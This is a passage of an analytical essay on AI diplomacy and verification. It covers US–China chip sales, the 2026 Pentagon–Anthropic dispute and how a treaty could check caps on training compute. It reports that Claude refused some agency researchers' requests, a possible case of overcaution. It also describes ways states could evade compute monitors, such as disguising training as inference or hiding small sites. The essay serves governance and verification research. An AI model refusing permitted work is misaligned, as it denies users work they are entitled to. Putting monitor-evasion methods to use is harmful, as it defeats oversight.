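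Chinese companies wanted the H200 and their government was rationing it, so weak demand cannot explain this. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family to Chinese customers in the three months to 25 October, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. According to The AZB's *600,000 Nvidia H200 Chips Await Shipment to China Amid Beijing's Import Curbs*, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland by late October, roughly three times the price a year earlier. That is over $110,000 per chip.

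The Information reported in July that officials had told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should use Chinese processors for inference, the running of models already trained. Weaker chips handle inference more easily than training, for which Chinese alternatives have yet to match the H200 and Nvidia's software. Beijing therefore seems to admit American chips only where Chinese ones fall short. That would fit a policy of seeking independent production without letting its AI companies fall behind in the meantime.

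Fear of sabotage fits less well. If officials believed that the H200 contained a hidden switch, they would be unlikely to want China's leading companies to train their best models on it. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than three million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500, at a total list price of over $35 billion. If Beijing admits those chips, general distrust of American hardware is an unlikely explanation. Security of supply is a stronger motive. In 2025 Washington blocked a chip and unblocked it within three months, and a company that builds its data centres around American processors must expect this to happen again.

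Beijing could also be holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States still withholds. Washington has already improved its offer once, from the H20 to the H200, but Beijing kept its restrictions. This counts against the bargaining explanation but does not disprove it, because Blackwell chips may be the offer that matters. Mainland sellers ask more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server, so the chips China cannot legally buy are the ones its companies value most.

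If Beijing is bargaining, it should relax its limits when Washington licenses Blackwell chips. If it wants independence, it should instead extend the limits to training as soon as Chinese chips are good enough, even if American ones are cheaper.

Chinese companies can also get American computing power by using chips abroad, either their own or rented, while data centres at home fill up with Chinese processors. The American side has begun to narrow this route. In November Nvidia reportedly asked its data-centre partners worldwide to earn at least 51 percent of their cloud revenue from customers outside China (Sen, *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens*). On 17 November Nvidia also told investors that it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China. It gave no reason, so the halt is weak evidence about either government's position.

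Washington appears to be protecting its lead. It sells an older chip, keeps the newest and caps the volume. Kessler defended the sales by saying they would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem". Critics doubt that Washington screens buyers adequately. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* relays a New York Times investigation, which found that one approved buyer, New Matrix, had an empty registered office and owners with ties to a restricted investment firm.

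The United States will thus sell access to prolong China's dependence, and China will buy it only until it no longer needs to. Both can gain from a limited trade in training chips, but the range of deals they would both accept shrinks as Chinese chips improve. A guaranteed supply might widen that range, but the United States has not offered one, and an American president could not bind the next to honor it.

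### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 a government and one of its suppliers reached a similar impasse. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two began to discuss a wider deployment, and the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Much of the correspondence that followed became public in litigation, and the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) quotes it at length.

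Anthropic would not give up two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its policy for the Pentagon already permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, and the company agreed to remove most of the remaining limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Anthropic also told the court that removing the two restrictions would contradict its "deeply held values". On 26 February Amodei said publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" grant the access the Pentagon wanted.

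The Pentagon would not accept a supplier's limits on lawful military operations. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI services contract. He told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Three days later he wrote that the Pentagon's position "will never waver".

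Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, exchanged draft contract language with Amodei for three months. Anthropic was willing to consider exceptions to its two limits, though Michael understood this to mean that officers would have to call the company for permission during an operation. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it preferred another one.

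Hegseth made two opposing threats. If Anthropic did not agree by 27 February, he would designate it a risk to the military supply chain and shut it out of government work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel supplies it considers essential, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. On the day of the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

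On the morning of 4 March, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft, "I think we are very close here." The email does not show which side had moved, or whether a text that satisfied the lawyers would have satisfied Hegseth. But the private positions were evidently closer than the two sides' public statements of principle suggested.

The practical difference was also small. The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It was therefore asking for recognition of a right it said it would not exercise, which suggests that its objection concerned standing, meaning the authority to decide. Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude after delivering the model and has no technical means of enforcing the restrictions, so it was withholding consent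 to acts it could neither detect nor prevent. That fits Baron and Spranca's account of a sacred value as a rule about one's own conduct. Each still had a practical reason to insist. A later administration could change its intentions and would already have Anthropic's written permission, while the Pentagon faced the risk that a commander might hesitate over whether an operation fell under a disputed clause.

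The Pentagon also argued that the dispute concerned the reliability of its access. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable the model or alter its behaviour in the middle of a war. The government later conceded that Anthropic has no access that would let it do this to models it has delivered. The remaining concern was that Claude's training could make it refuse a task. Thayer (2026) defends the department's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

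Two courts considered the same events but disagreed about what the Pentagon was protecting. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. Her reasons included the contradiction between calling Anthropic essential and calling it a threat, the email of 4 March, and the government's later discussions with Anthropic about using its new model, Mythos. She set the designation aside but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

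On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. Judge Gregory Katsas observed that Anthropic had advocated limits on AI for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused the contract term. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. The statute in the California case requires a hostile motive, but the Washington majority held that the one before it does not, so training a model to decline certain tasks could count as manipulating the model. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces restrictions the government dislikes, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

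The evidence on reliability is mixed. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court relied on the government's evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had described a potential operation as a breach of its terms. Lin's order attributes the refusals to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial version of Claude and records that Anthropic worked to fix the problem. A separate complaint was that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

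Katsas's timeline is good evidence that the contract triggered the designation. It explains less well why Hegseth tried to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. Dropping Anthropic would have been enough to protect the Pentagon's freedom to operate. The wider ban makes more sense as a way to defend the Pentagon's authority in the eyes of other suppliers, although the appeals court accepted that a clean break was more practical than reviewing Claude's uses system by system.

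Refusing put Anthropic's revenue at risk, which is some evidence of sincerity. The company told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But its reported valuation rose above $900 billion after the exclusion, so it could afford the loss. The Pentagon had other vendors. Both sides therefore had good alternatives to a deal, and Tenbrunsel and colleagues found that people who stood on principle were most likely to deadlock in that situation.

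The dispute was still open in late 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that federal contractors that rely on Claude risk breaching their contracts unless Anthropic prevails.

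### Those who refuse to permit a use

Anthropic's refusal differs from Iran's because the company was denying a capability to somebody else. People who refuse to supply AI for weapons may object to the technology, to machines deciding to kill, or to their own part in it. Negotiators therefore need different tests for these objections, such as whether the objector would accept the same software if a human chose each target, whether a more accurate machine would be acceptable, and whether it would help if another supplier did the work.

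Anthropic says it accepts military AI but objects to models choosing targets on their own, because today's models make too many mistakes. Having a human choose the targets would meet that objection, and a sufficiently reliable model might too. Its objection to mass surveillance depends less on accuracy, since a more capable model would make the surveillance more thorough.

Pope Francis took a different position at the G7 summit in June 2024, where he asked leaders to ban lethal autonomous weapons and said that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. He was not rejecting AI itself, since he also spoke warmly of what it could do for medicine and education. Making the weapons more accurate would not resolve his objection, which is to a machine making the choice. Jungherr and colleagues measured public views on much the same principle in their survey.

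In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage for human analysts. They did not want their company to take part in war, so human control did not satisfy them. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. This satisfied employees who objected only to their own involvement, but not anyone who wanted the programme to end, because other companies took over the work. Google withdrew the promise in February 2025.

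On autonomous weapons, a negotiator who offers human control over every strike could therefore satisfy the Pope and, for now, Anthropic, but not the Google employees. Offering better targeting might eventually satisfy only Anthropic.

### Which objects the parties bargained over

The parties conceded quantities most easily and kept what they cared about. Iran gave up two-thirds of its centrifuges in 2015 but kept enrichment at home, Beijing lets in American chips in lots of about 10,000 but has kept its domestic chip industry, and Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two limits.

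Negotiators have overcome a refusal over standing once, in 2004, when the Europeans found wording that let Iran stop enriching without admitting a duty to stop. They may have come close again in March 2026, when Michael and Amodei were exchanging drafts. Both cases involved negotiating a text, and neither shows what money could have achieved. Refusals based on a desire for independence have been harder to overcome, but neither Iran nor China has ever received an offer of supply that it had good reason to believe. The American chip sales show only that Washington will trade on terms that preserve its lead, since nobody has yet offered it enough to test whether it would give that lead up.

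## Which limits on AI can be verified

A government that distrusts a rival's promises may still accept a limit on AI if it can check that the rival complies. How well it can check depends on what is limited. Inspectors can count chips, but a drone that chose its own target may look exactly like one that a person steered.

The available verification methods also depend on how much the inspected state cooperates. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) divides them into three groups: national technical means, such as satellites, which need little or no cooperation; inspections, which need the state's permission; and methods that depend on rules about the hardware.

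| Object | What an inspector observes | Access needed | Available now | Still to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Chips, buildings, cooling plant, power use | Entry to sites, or none for satellites | Counting, cameras, satellite images | Chips that reliably report their location |
| Large training runs | Usage records, power draw, network traffic | Records and meters at the data centre | Billing records, coarse power monitoring | Trusted recomputation, tamper-resistant monitors |
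| Use of a running model | Requests and answers, or a signed report about them | Private data, or the hardware that handles it | Companies' own filters | Checks that reveal a breach but not the data |
| Research on algorithms | Code, staff, small experiments | Offices, computers and people | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Automated code review that both sides trust |
| Autonomy in a weapon | Electronics, software, records of attacks | The weapon or military files | Each state's own reviews | Nearly everything else |

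*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025), is the broadest survey of the subject. It assesses which agreements states could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. States could already verify a joint AI project with pooled resources. They could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could within five years. For AI-enabled weapons, verification is "very limited" now and would still be "limited" after five years.

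These ratings rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. One is that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Another is that a treaty may have to cover computers that hold military secrets.

### The size of a forbidden run

Suppose two countries ban any training run above 10²⁶ operations. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a run of that size takes

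10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so a developer who wants to finish the run in 90 days needs about 32,000 chips. With a tenth as many chips, the run takes about 900 days. A violator needs either many chips or a long time, and inspectors can look for both.

### Registering and locating chips

The first step is a register in which each country declares the chips it has and where they are, and manufacturers report every new one. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider this feasible because so few companies are involved. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. If tracking failed, governments could still halt production. The industry may not stay this concentrated,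 however. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) points out that China is investing heavily in its own chipmaking.

Inspectors visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show that none are removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says inspectors could start immediately if governments let them in.

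Chips could also report their own location. A server at a known place sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres, and several servers together narrow the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The weak point is that present chips do not protect the secret key that proves their identity well enough against a state that has the chip in its laboratory.

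The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works in a similar way, comparing each state's itemised list of nuclear material with its own inspection results and with public information. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 of the agency's tools. She rates a shared database of public information as highly feasible, since researchers could build it without anyone's consent. She gives voluntary reporting by AI companies a medium rating, and compulsory hardware inventories a low one because no international body has the power to demand inventories. Scher and Thiergart's view that inspectors could start immediately is compatible with these ratings, because they assume that governments want an agreement, while Krawec asks what could happen without one.

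The comparison with nuclear safeguards no longer holds once the chips are in use. Enrichment leaves uranium particles that inspectors can collect and analyse long afterwards, but a chip keeps no physical trace of the models it has trained. Inspectors can work out how much a country could have computed by counting its chips, but they cannot determine from that count what the chips were used to compute.

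### Checking what the declared chips did

Inspectors need usage records for that. Data centre operators already log which chips ran which job, if only to bill customers. Inspectors can use these logs to check whether enough chip time is unaccounted for to hide a forbidden run. A site with 100,000 chips has 7.8 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds available in 90 days, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would use about a third of them. To rule out such a run at that site in that period, inspectors must confirm the records for at least two-thirds of the chip time. In practice they need to confirm more, since a run can last longer than 90 days or use several sites.

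Inspectors can check training records by repeating some of the work. While training a model, the operator regularly saves its current state and gives the inspectors a hash of each saved file. A hash is a short code computed from a file that hides the file's contents but no longer matches if anyone alters it. The inspectors later choose a segment of the run, and the operator gives them the saved state from the start of that segment and the data used in it. They rerun the segment to see whether they arrive at the next saved state. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a commercial system of this kind, in which customers who pay a company to adapt a model can recompute small parts of the job.

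Sampling keeps the cost down. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and inspectors recompute *n* segments chosen at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If a third of the records are false, eight checks give a 96 percent chance of finding one. If 1 percent are false, inspectors need about 300 checks for a similar chance. These figures assume that a check always exposes a false record. But hardware noise can make two honest runs differ slightly, so inspectors have to decide how large a difference to tolerate.

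Verification also requires a computer that neither side suspects of leaking its secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, perhaps in a third country, that both sides would build and guard together. Nothing could enter or leave without both sides' consent. They think construction could begin now, but they know of no public solution to some of the security problems and consider it a major uncertainty for the whole field whether such a data centre is feasible.

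Monitoring the hardware is another way to confirm records. The most direct method would be to count operations inside each chip. The H100 already has counters, but its designers built them to find faults, not to resist falsification by the chip's owner. Separate devices outside the chip may be easier to introduce, because they do not need the most advanced manufacturing and both sides can examine them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that taps a cluster's network cables and records the traffic for later checks. The design is still schematic, and it would not cover undeclared chips.

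Power use may also show what a chip is doing. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought it would be difficult to classify a chip's work this way if a state tried to deceive inspectors. Recent experiments are more encouraging. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp recorded the power draw of one Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software separated training from inference and from other work with 97 percent accuracy. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. For three of these, a detector that had learned from the other disguises but not the one being tested still caught at least 99 percent of the training.

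Because a treaty would rarely allow a probe on every chip, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a meter for a whole data centre. When thousands of chips train a model in step, they alternate between calculating and communicating about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. The modelling indicates that a meter outside the operator's control can detect this rhythm and that hiding it is expensive. But other work with the same rhythm also triggers the detector, so an alarm would justify a closer look but not an accusation.

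A cap limits the amount of training, so inspectors also need to measure training, not just recognise it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) addresses this measurement problem. Every operation uses energy, so a site's total energy use puts a ceiling on the work it can have done. The ceiling is loose unless inspectors know how efficiently the chips were running. The latest work, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), checks a chip's electrical current against the job its operator has declared. Its measurements also come from an H200, a much smaller scale than a hall of 32,000 chips.

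Inspectors could instead make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a model's written answers but not the far larger exchanges that training requires, and inspectors could check the connections without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart find this especially promising, but Ansari is more sceptical and rates limits built into the chips as speculative. Companies have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, over ordinary internet connections between continents. If such methods start to work for the largest models, slow connections will no longer prevent a forbidden run.

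### Searching for undeclared sites

These checks apply only to chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would be the first part of the system to fail as the cap was lowered.

Satellite images can reveal a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits into a shipping container. In one test, image-analysis software found every data centre above 10 MW in satellite images but missed all four of the smaller ones.

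Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set strict caps, ranging from 10²⁴ operations, in a draft treaty against superintelligence, to 10²⁷. Combining the worked example's assumptions with Koopmanschap and Barten's power figure shows how much the choice of cap matters.

| Cap (operations) | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 320 MW |
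| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 3 MW |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.3 MW |

Satellites should find sites as large as those in the first two rows if nobody tries to hide them. Sites in the last two rows would not stand out from ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 MW, and millions of other businesses use about that much electricity.

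Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, although they think sites at the upper end would be hard to hide. A site with 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. Their figures for satellite detection rest on a single public analysis, however, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

Sales records can help trace chips that satellites miss. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Those would be enough for about 30 forbidden runs at once, so a cap that began tomorrow would depend heavily on whistleblowers and spies. The number of untraced chips would fall as they wore out, provided the register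 recorded every new one.

### How better algorithms weaken a fixed cap

A fixed cap restricts developers less each year as they learn to do the same work with less compute. If the compute needed for the models a treaty is meant to prevent halves every nine months, as it did in image recognition, it will fall about tenfold in 30 months. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take 10²⁵, which 3,200 chips can perform in 90 days. After five years it would take 10²⁴ operations, which 320 chips can perform in 90 days.

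The parties can lower the cap to keep up, but each reduction makes a violation smaller and harder to find. In this example, a cap of 10²⁶ starts well within the range that satellites can detect, but within 30 months the cap that covers the same model has fallen below that range.

Training is also not the only source of a model's abilities. Ansari notes that developers can let a finished model compute for longer before it answers, use a large model to teach a smaller one, or adapt an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. He concludes that regulators will eventually have to test what models can do as well as count operations. But such tests are unreliable too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work notes that in 2026 AI capabilities were still improving faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

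### How long a system would take to build

Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could make a few key data centres verifiable in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense work. Scher and Thiergart, who are less optimistic about the technology, say the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research first, but that inspectors with physical access could often be used instead. Ansari cites an estimate that monitors built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

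Much of the disagreement is about which hardware to use. Harack and colleagues avoid the longest delay by relying on existing security features and devices outside the chip. Scher and Thiergart also favour a secure processor that engineers could attach to existing chips, and expect one version to take less than two years to design and test. All the estimates assume strong political support, and nobody has yet run such a system at the scale a treaty would require.

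They also differ over how secure the hardware must be. Harack and colleagues want a system that could protect military secrets even from very capable attackers. Ansari argues that monitors do not have to withstand every attack by a state, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. This standard, which he takes from the IAEA, suits a treaty whose members can respond in time, but is less suitable if one secret training run could give the violator a decisive lead.

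The estimates are not independent, because Aaron Scher also co-wrote the Oxford Martin report. He works at MIRI, which believes that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. Researchers with that view have a strong reason to look for workable checks, and perhaps to be hopeful about them.

### What a running model is used for

A treaty might restrict how a trained model is used, for example by banning its use in cyberattacks. Such rules are harder to check than a cap on training because inspectors would have to examine private exchanges with the model, and the same exchange can be legal or illegal depending on who is asking. A request to find flaws in software may come from the company that wrote it or from someone who plans to attack it.

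Sampling also works badly for detecting dangerous uses of AI. A modest number of checks will probably find a large training run because it leaves many records, but a dangerous use may involve only a few exchanges. If one exchange in a million breaks the rules, 300 random checks have a 0.03 percent chance of finding a violation, and a 95 percent chance requires about three million checks. Inspectors would therefore need software that screens nearly every exchange. Many AI companies already screen their own traffic, but a foreign government cannot tell whether they screen all of it.

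*Beyond Training* (2026) assesses 20 mechanisms for governing models in use. One of the more mature relies on a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that hides the data it processes but issues a signed statement that the computation took place inside it. The study rates this mechanism as achievable in the near term. Zero-knowledge proofs, which would show mathematically that a stated computation produced a given answer, still need research. Inspectors might use either method to confirm that an approved model was running, but neither would show what the user did with the answer.

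These methods also work only if inspectors know where the model is. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping its files in a few well-guarded data centres and monitoring those closely. This cannot work once a model's developers have published its files. Governments give up less under a use limit than under a capability limit, but for large AI models a use limit is harder to verify.

### Research on algorithms

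Since better algorithms undermine a cap on compute, some proposals would restrict research on algorithms as well. Scher (2026) considers 28 ways to check that laboratories comply in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. Most involve monitoring people and documents, because the experiments can use very little compute. He cites a study which found that about half the innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ operations, to develop. At the rate in the worked example, eight chips perform that many operations in less than four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

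The researchers are easier to find than the computers. Scher thinks tens of thousands of people could advance the most capable models. To expose secret projects, he would rely mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. He suggests offering asylum to informants and their families, and rewards modelled on an American programme for reporting financial fraud, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In declared laboratories, he favours having AI systems read all the code and alert inspectors only to possible violations. Both sides would have to trust the AI reviewer, and inspectors would have to know that the laboratory had given it all the code.

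Inspectors might still be able to detect a secret project when it needs a big cluster. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to test them at scale. If inspectors monitor all the big clusters, they can check the training code there for unpublished methods. This safeguard weakens as compute requirements fall. Whistleblowing also becomes less useful as AI systems take over more of the research, because fewer people know about the project.

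Scher deliberately leaves open which research a treaty should forbid. This is a serious gap because Lamberth and Scharre found that successful limits clearly separate what is allowed from what is forbidden, and a new training method may help build a medical model as well as a dangerous one.

### Whether a weapon is in an autonomous mode

Since the same drone can run under human or machine control, an inspector has to examine its software. The inspection shows only which version the drone has that day, because the owner can install another afterwards. Harack and colleagues call this the software update problem.

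A state could offer partial evidence that a weapon isn't fully autonomous. It could open the weapon and show that its software has no connection to the trigger, so that the command to fire must come from outside. But inspectors would have to examine every weapon of that type, and the owner could rewire them later. Even if the command comes from outside, a person may not have sent it. The state could also show that the weapon has too little computing power for full autonomy, but more efficient software would weaken that limit, as it weakens caps on the computing power used for training.

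It might also be possible to approve a particular AI model and then confirm that the weapon contains only that model. The weapon's electronics would display a fingerprint of the installed software, which inspectors could compare with the approved model's fingerprint. Nobody is known to have built suitable hardware, and Harack and colleagues think doing so would take several years of focused work, if it is possible at all. Armies also update their software often, and each new version would need approval.

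The remaining proposal, which Gubrud and Altmann made in 2013, is for armed forces to keep records of engagements so that investigators can later review what the weapon did. The weapon or its control station would store the sensor data, what the operator saw and the operator's commands. It would also produce a hash of each record, which the state could hand over at the time without revealing the contents. If someone questioned an attack months later, the state would produce the record, and investigators would check it against the hash.

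Harack and colleagues regard use as the hardest thing to verify about a weapon, yet checking hashed records of attacks is the scheme that needs no speculative technology. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the record since the state handed the hash over, but not that the record was accurate or that the state recorded every attack. Investigators could see that an operator pressed a button two seconds after an alert, but they would still have to decide whether that counts as human control. The review may deter misuse or help settle what the law requires, but because it comes after the attack, it gives no warning of a breakout.

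The records would also expose tactics and equipment, which is one reason states refuse inspectors. Software in a neutral data centre could examine them and report only whether the attack was lawful, but someone would first have to turn the laws of war into rules a program can apply. For now, states mostly check their own weapons against their own reading of the law, and other governments see very little of how they do it.

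## Why states refuse inspection, and how much verification is enough

A government that refuses inspection may still accept the limit that inspectors want to check. In the early 1980s the United States offered to abolish a class of missiles if inspectors could visit any missile site at any time. American officials still wanted to abolish the missiles but later concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. A government may also accept monitoring but refuse a limit. For example, two countries might tell each other about their large training runs while rejecting any cap on them.

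A negotiator can find out whether a government objects to the limit itself or to what else inspectors might learn by asking whether it would accept the limit if the check revealed nothing except compliance. Some governments may answer that no foreigner can enter a military base, whatever they would see there. That may be a sacred value about sovereignty, and only a check from outside the base would respect it.

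### What inspectors see besides compliance

Fearon asked why states fight costly wars instead of reaching a deal. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask the same about arms races, since rivals should usually be able to find a deal that saves both of them money and preserves the balance of power. They argue that a state could remove its rival's fear of secret cheating, which is the usual explanation for why such deals fail, by letting inspectors see as much as they need. In their account, states hold back because the inspectors would also learn things an enemy could use.

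Suppose a limit on training runs is worth 10 to each of two countries, compared with a race. Country B would gain 30 by cheating undetected and nothing if inspectors caught it. If they catch cheating with probability *p*, B complies as long as

10 ≥ 30(1 − *p*),

so *p* must be at least 0.67. But the same access shows country A where B does its military computing and how to disable it. Suppose A could gain 12*p* by using this knowledge against B. A then keeps the deal only if 10 ≥ 12*p*, so *p* can be at most 0.83. Any level of access between 0.67 and 0.83 supports a deal.

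If B's data centres hold more secrets, A might gain 20*p* and would keep the deal only if *p* is at most 0.5. No level of inspection would then satisfy both countries, and B has good reason to refuse even if it never meant to cheat. This is a commitment problem, because A cannot promise to forget what its inspectors saw. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when both sides can arm.

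The leading example is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. The United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. The inspectors wanted to search the palaces where Saddam lived, and they needed access to the office that had hidden the weapons programmes, which also handled his personal security. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting a request from the inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had weapons to hide.

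The recordings are good evidence of Saddam's motive. Coe and Vaynman also claim that without this danger Iraq would have accepted full inspection and avoided the war. That claim is harder to support. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and entered a presidential palace within weeks, but the United States invaded the following March. Iraq had also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so American distrust had some basis.

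Inspection can expose a state's weakness to its allies as well as its enemies. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had. Britain had guaranteed France's security against Germany, and ministers feared the French would see that the guarantee was worthless. The same powers did agree to limit large warships, because spies and reporters could follow battleship construction without inspectors.

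### Where AI belongs

The two obstacles to restraint that Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe identify also make this trade-off severe. Inspectors need to see more when military and civilian uses look alike, and they learn more that is unrelated to compliance when the technology is deeply integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Vaynman and Volpe rated past technologies on both obstacles.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
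|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles in the 1970s: limits checked by satellite | Warships between the wars: limits checked without inspectors |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since the 1970s: almost no limits |

Vaynman and Volpe made the ratings themselves from historical cases whose outcomes they knew, so the pattern may look neater than it is. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they place AI in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control. They reject proposals for an AI version of the IAEA. Nuclear inspectors learn little about a country's conventional forces, whereas inspectors of AI models would probably need access to the algorithms, the training data and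 the plans for using the models.

This is right for trained models. The same model files can help plan deliveries or air strikes, and an inspector who knew how a government used them would learn about much of its work. Autonomy in weapons probably belongs in the same category, because inspectors would have to examine a drone's software to find it, and might also learn how to deceive the drone.

Large training runs fit better in the top right corner, beside the warships, if the limit covers every run above a certain size. Inspectors then only have to tell large runs from small ones, not military runs from civilian ones, and a large run needs tens of thousands of chips. But the limit also restricts civilian developers. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the interwar years, when a ban on all mechanised vehicles would have been easier to check than a ban on military ones but might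 have harmed the civilian economy too much.

Even so, training runs are harder to monitor than battleships. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Inspectors who checked the size of a run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Governments might therefore accept a cap on large runs but refuse to let anyone inspect the cluster. As better algorithms shrink the runs that matter, this limit will also move towards the dead zone.

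### Three inspections or seven

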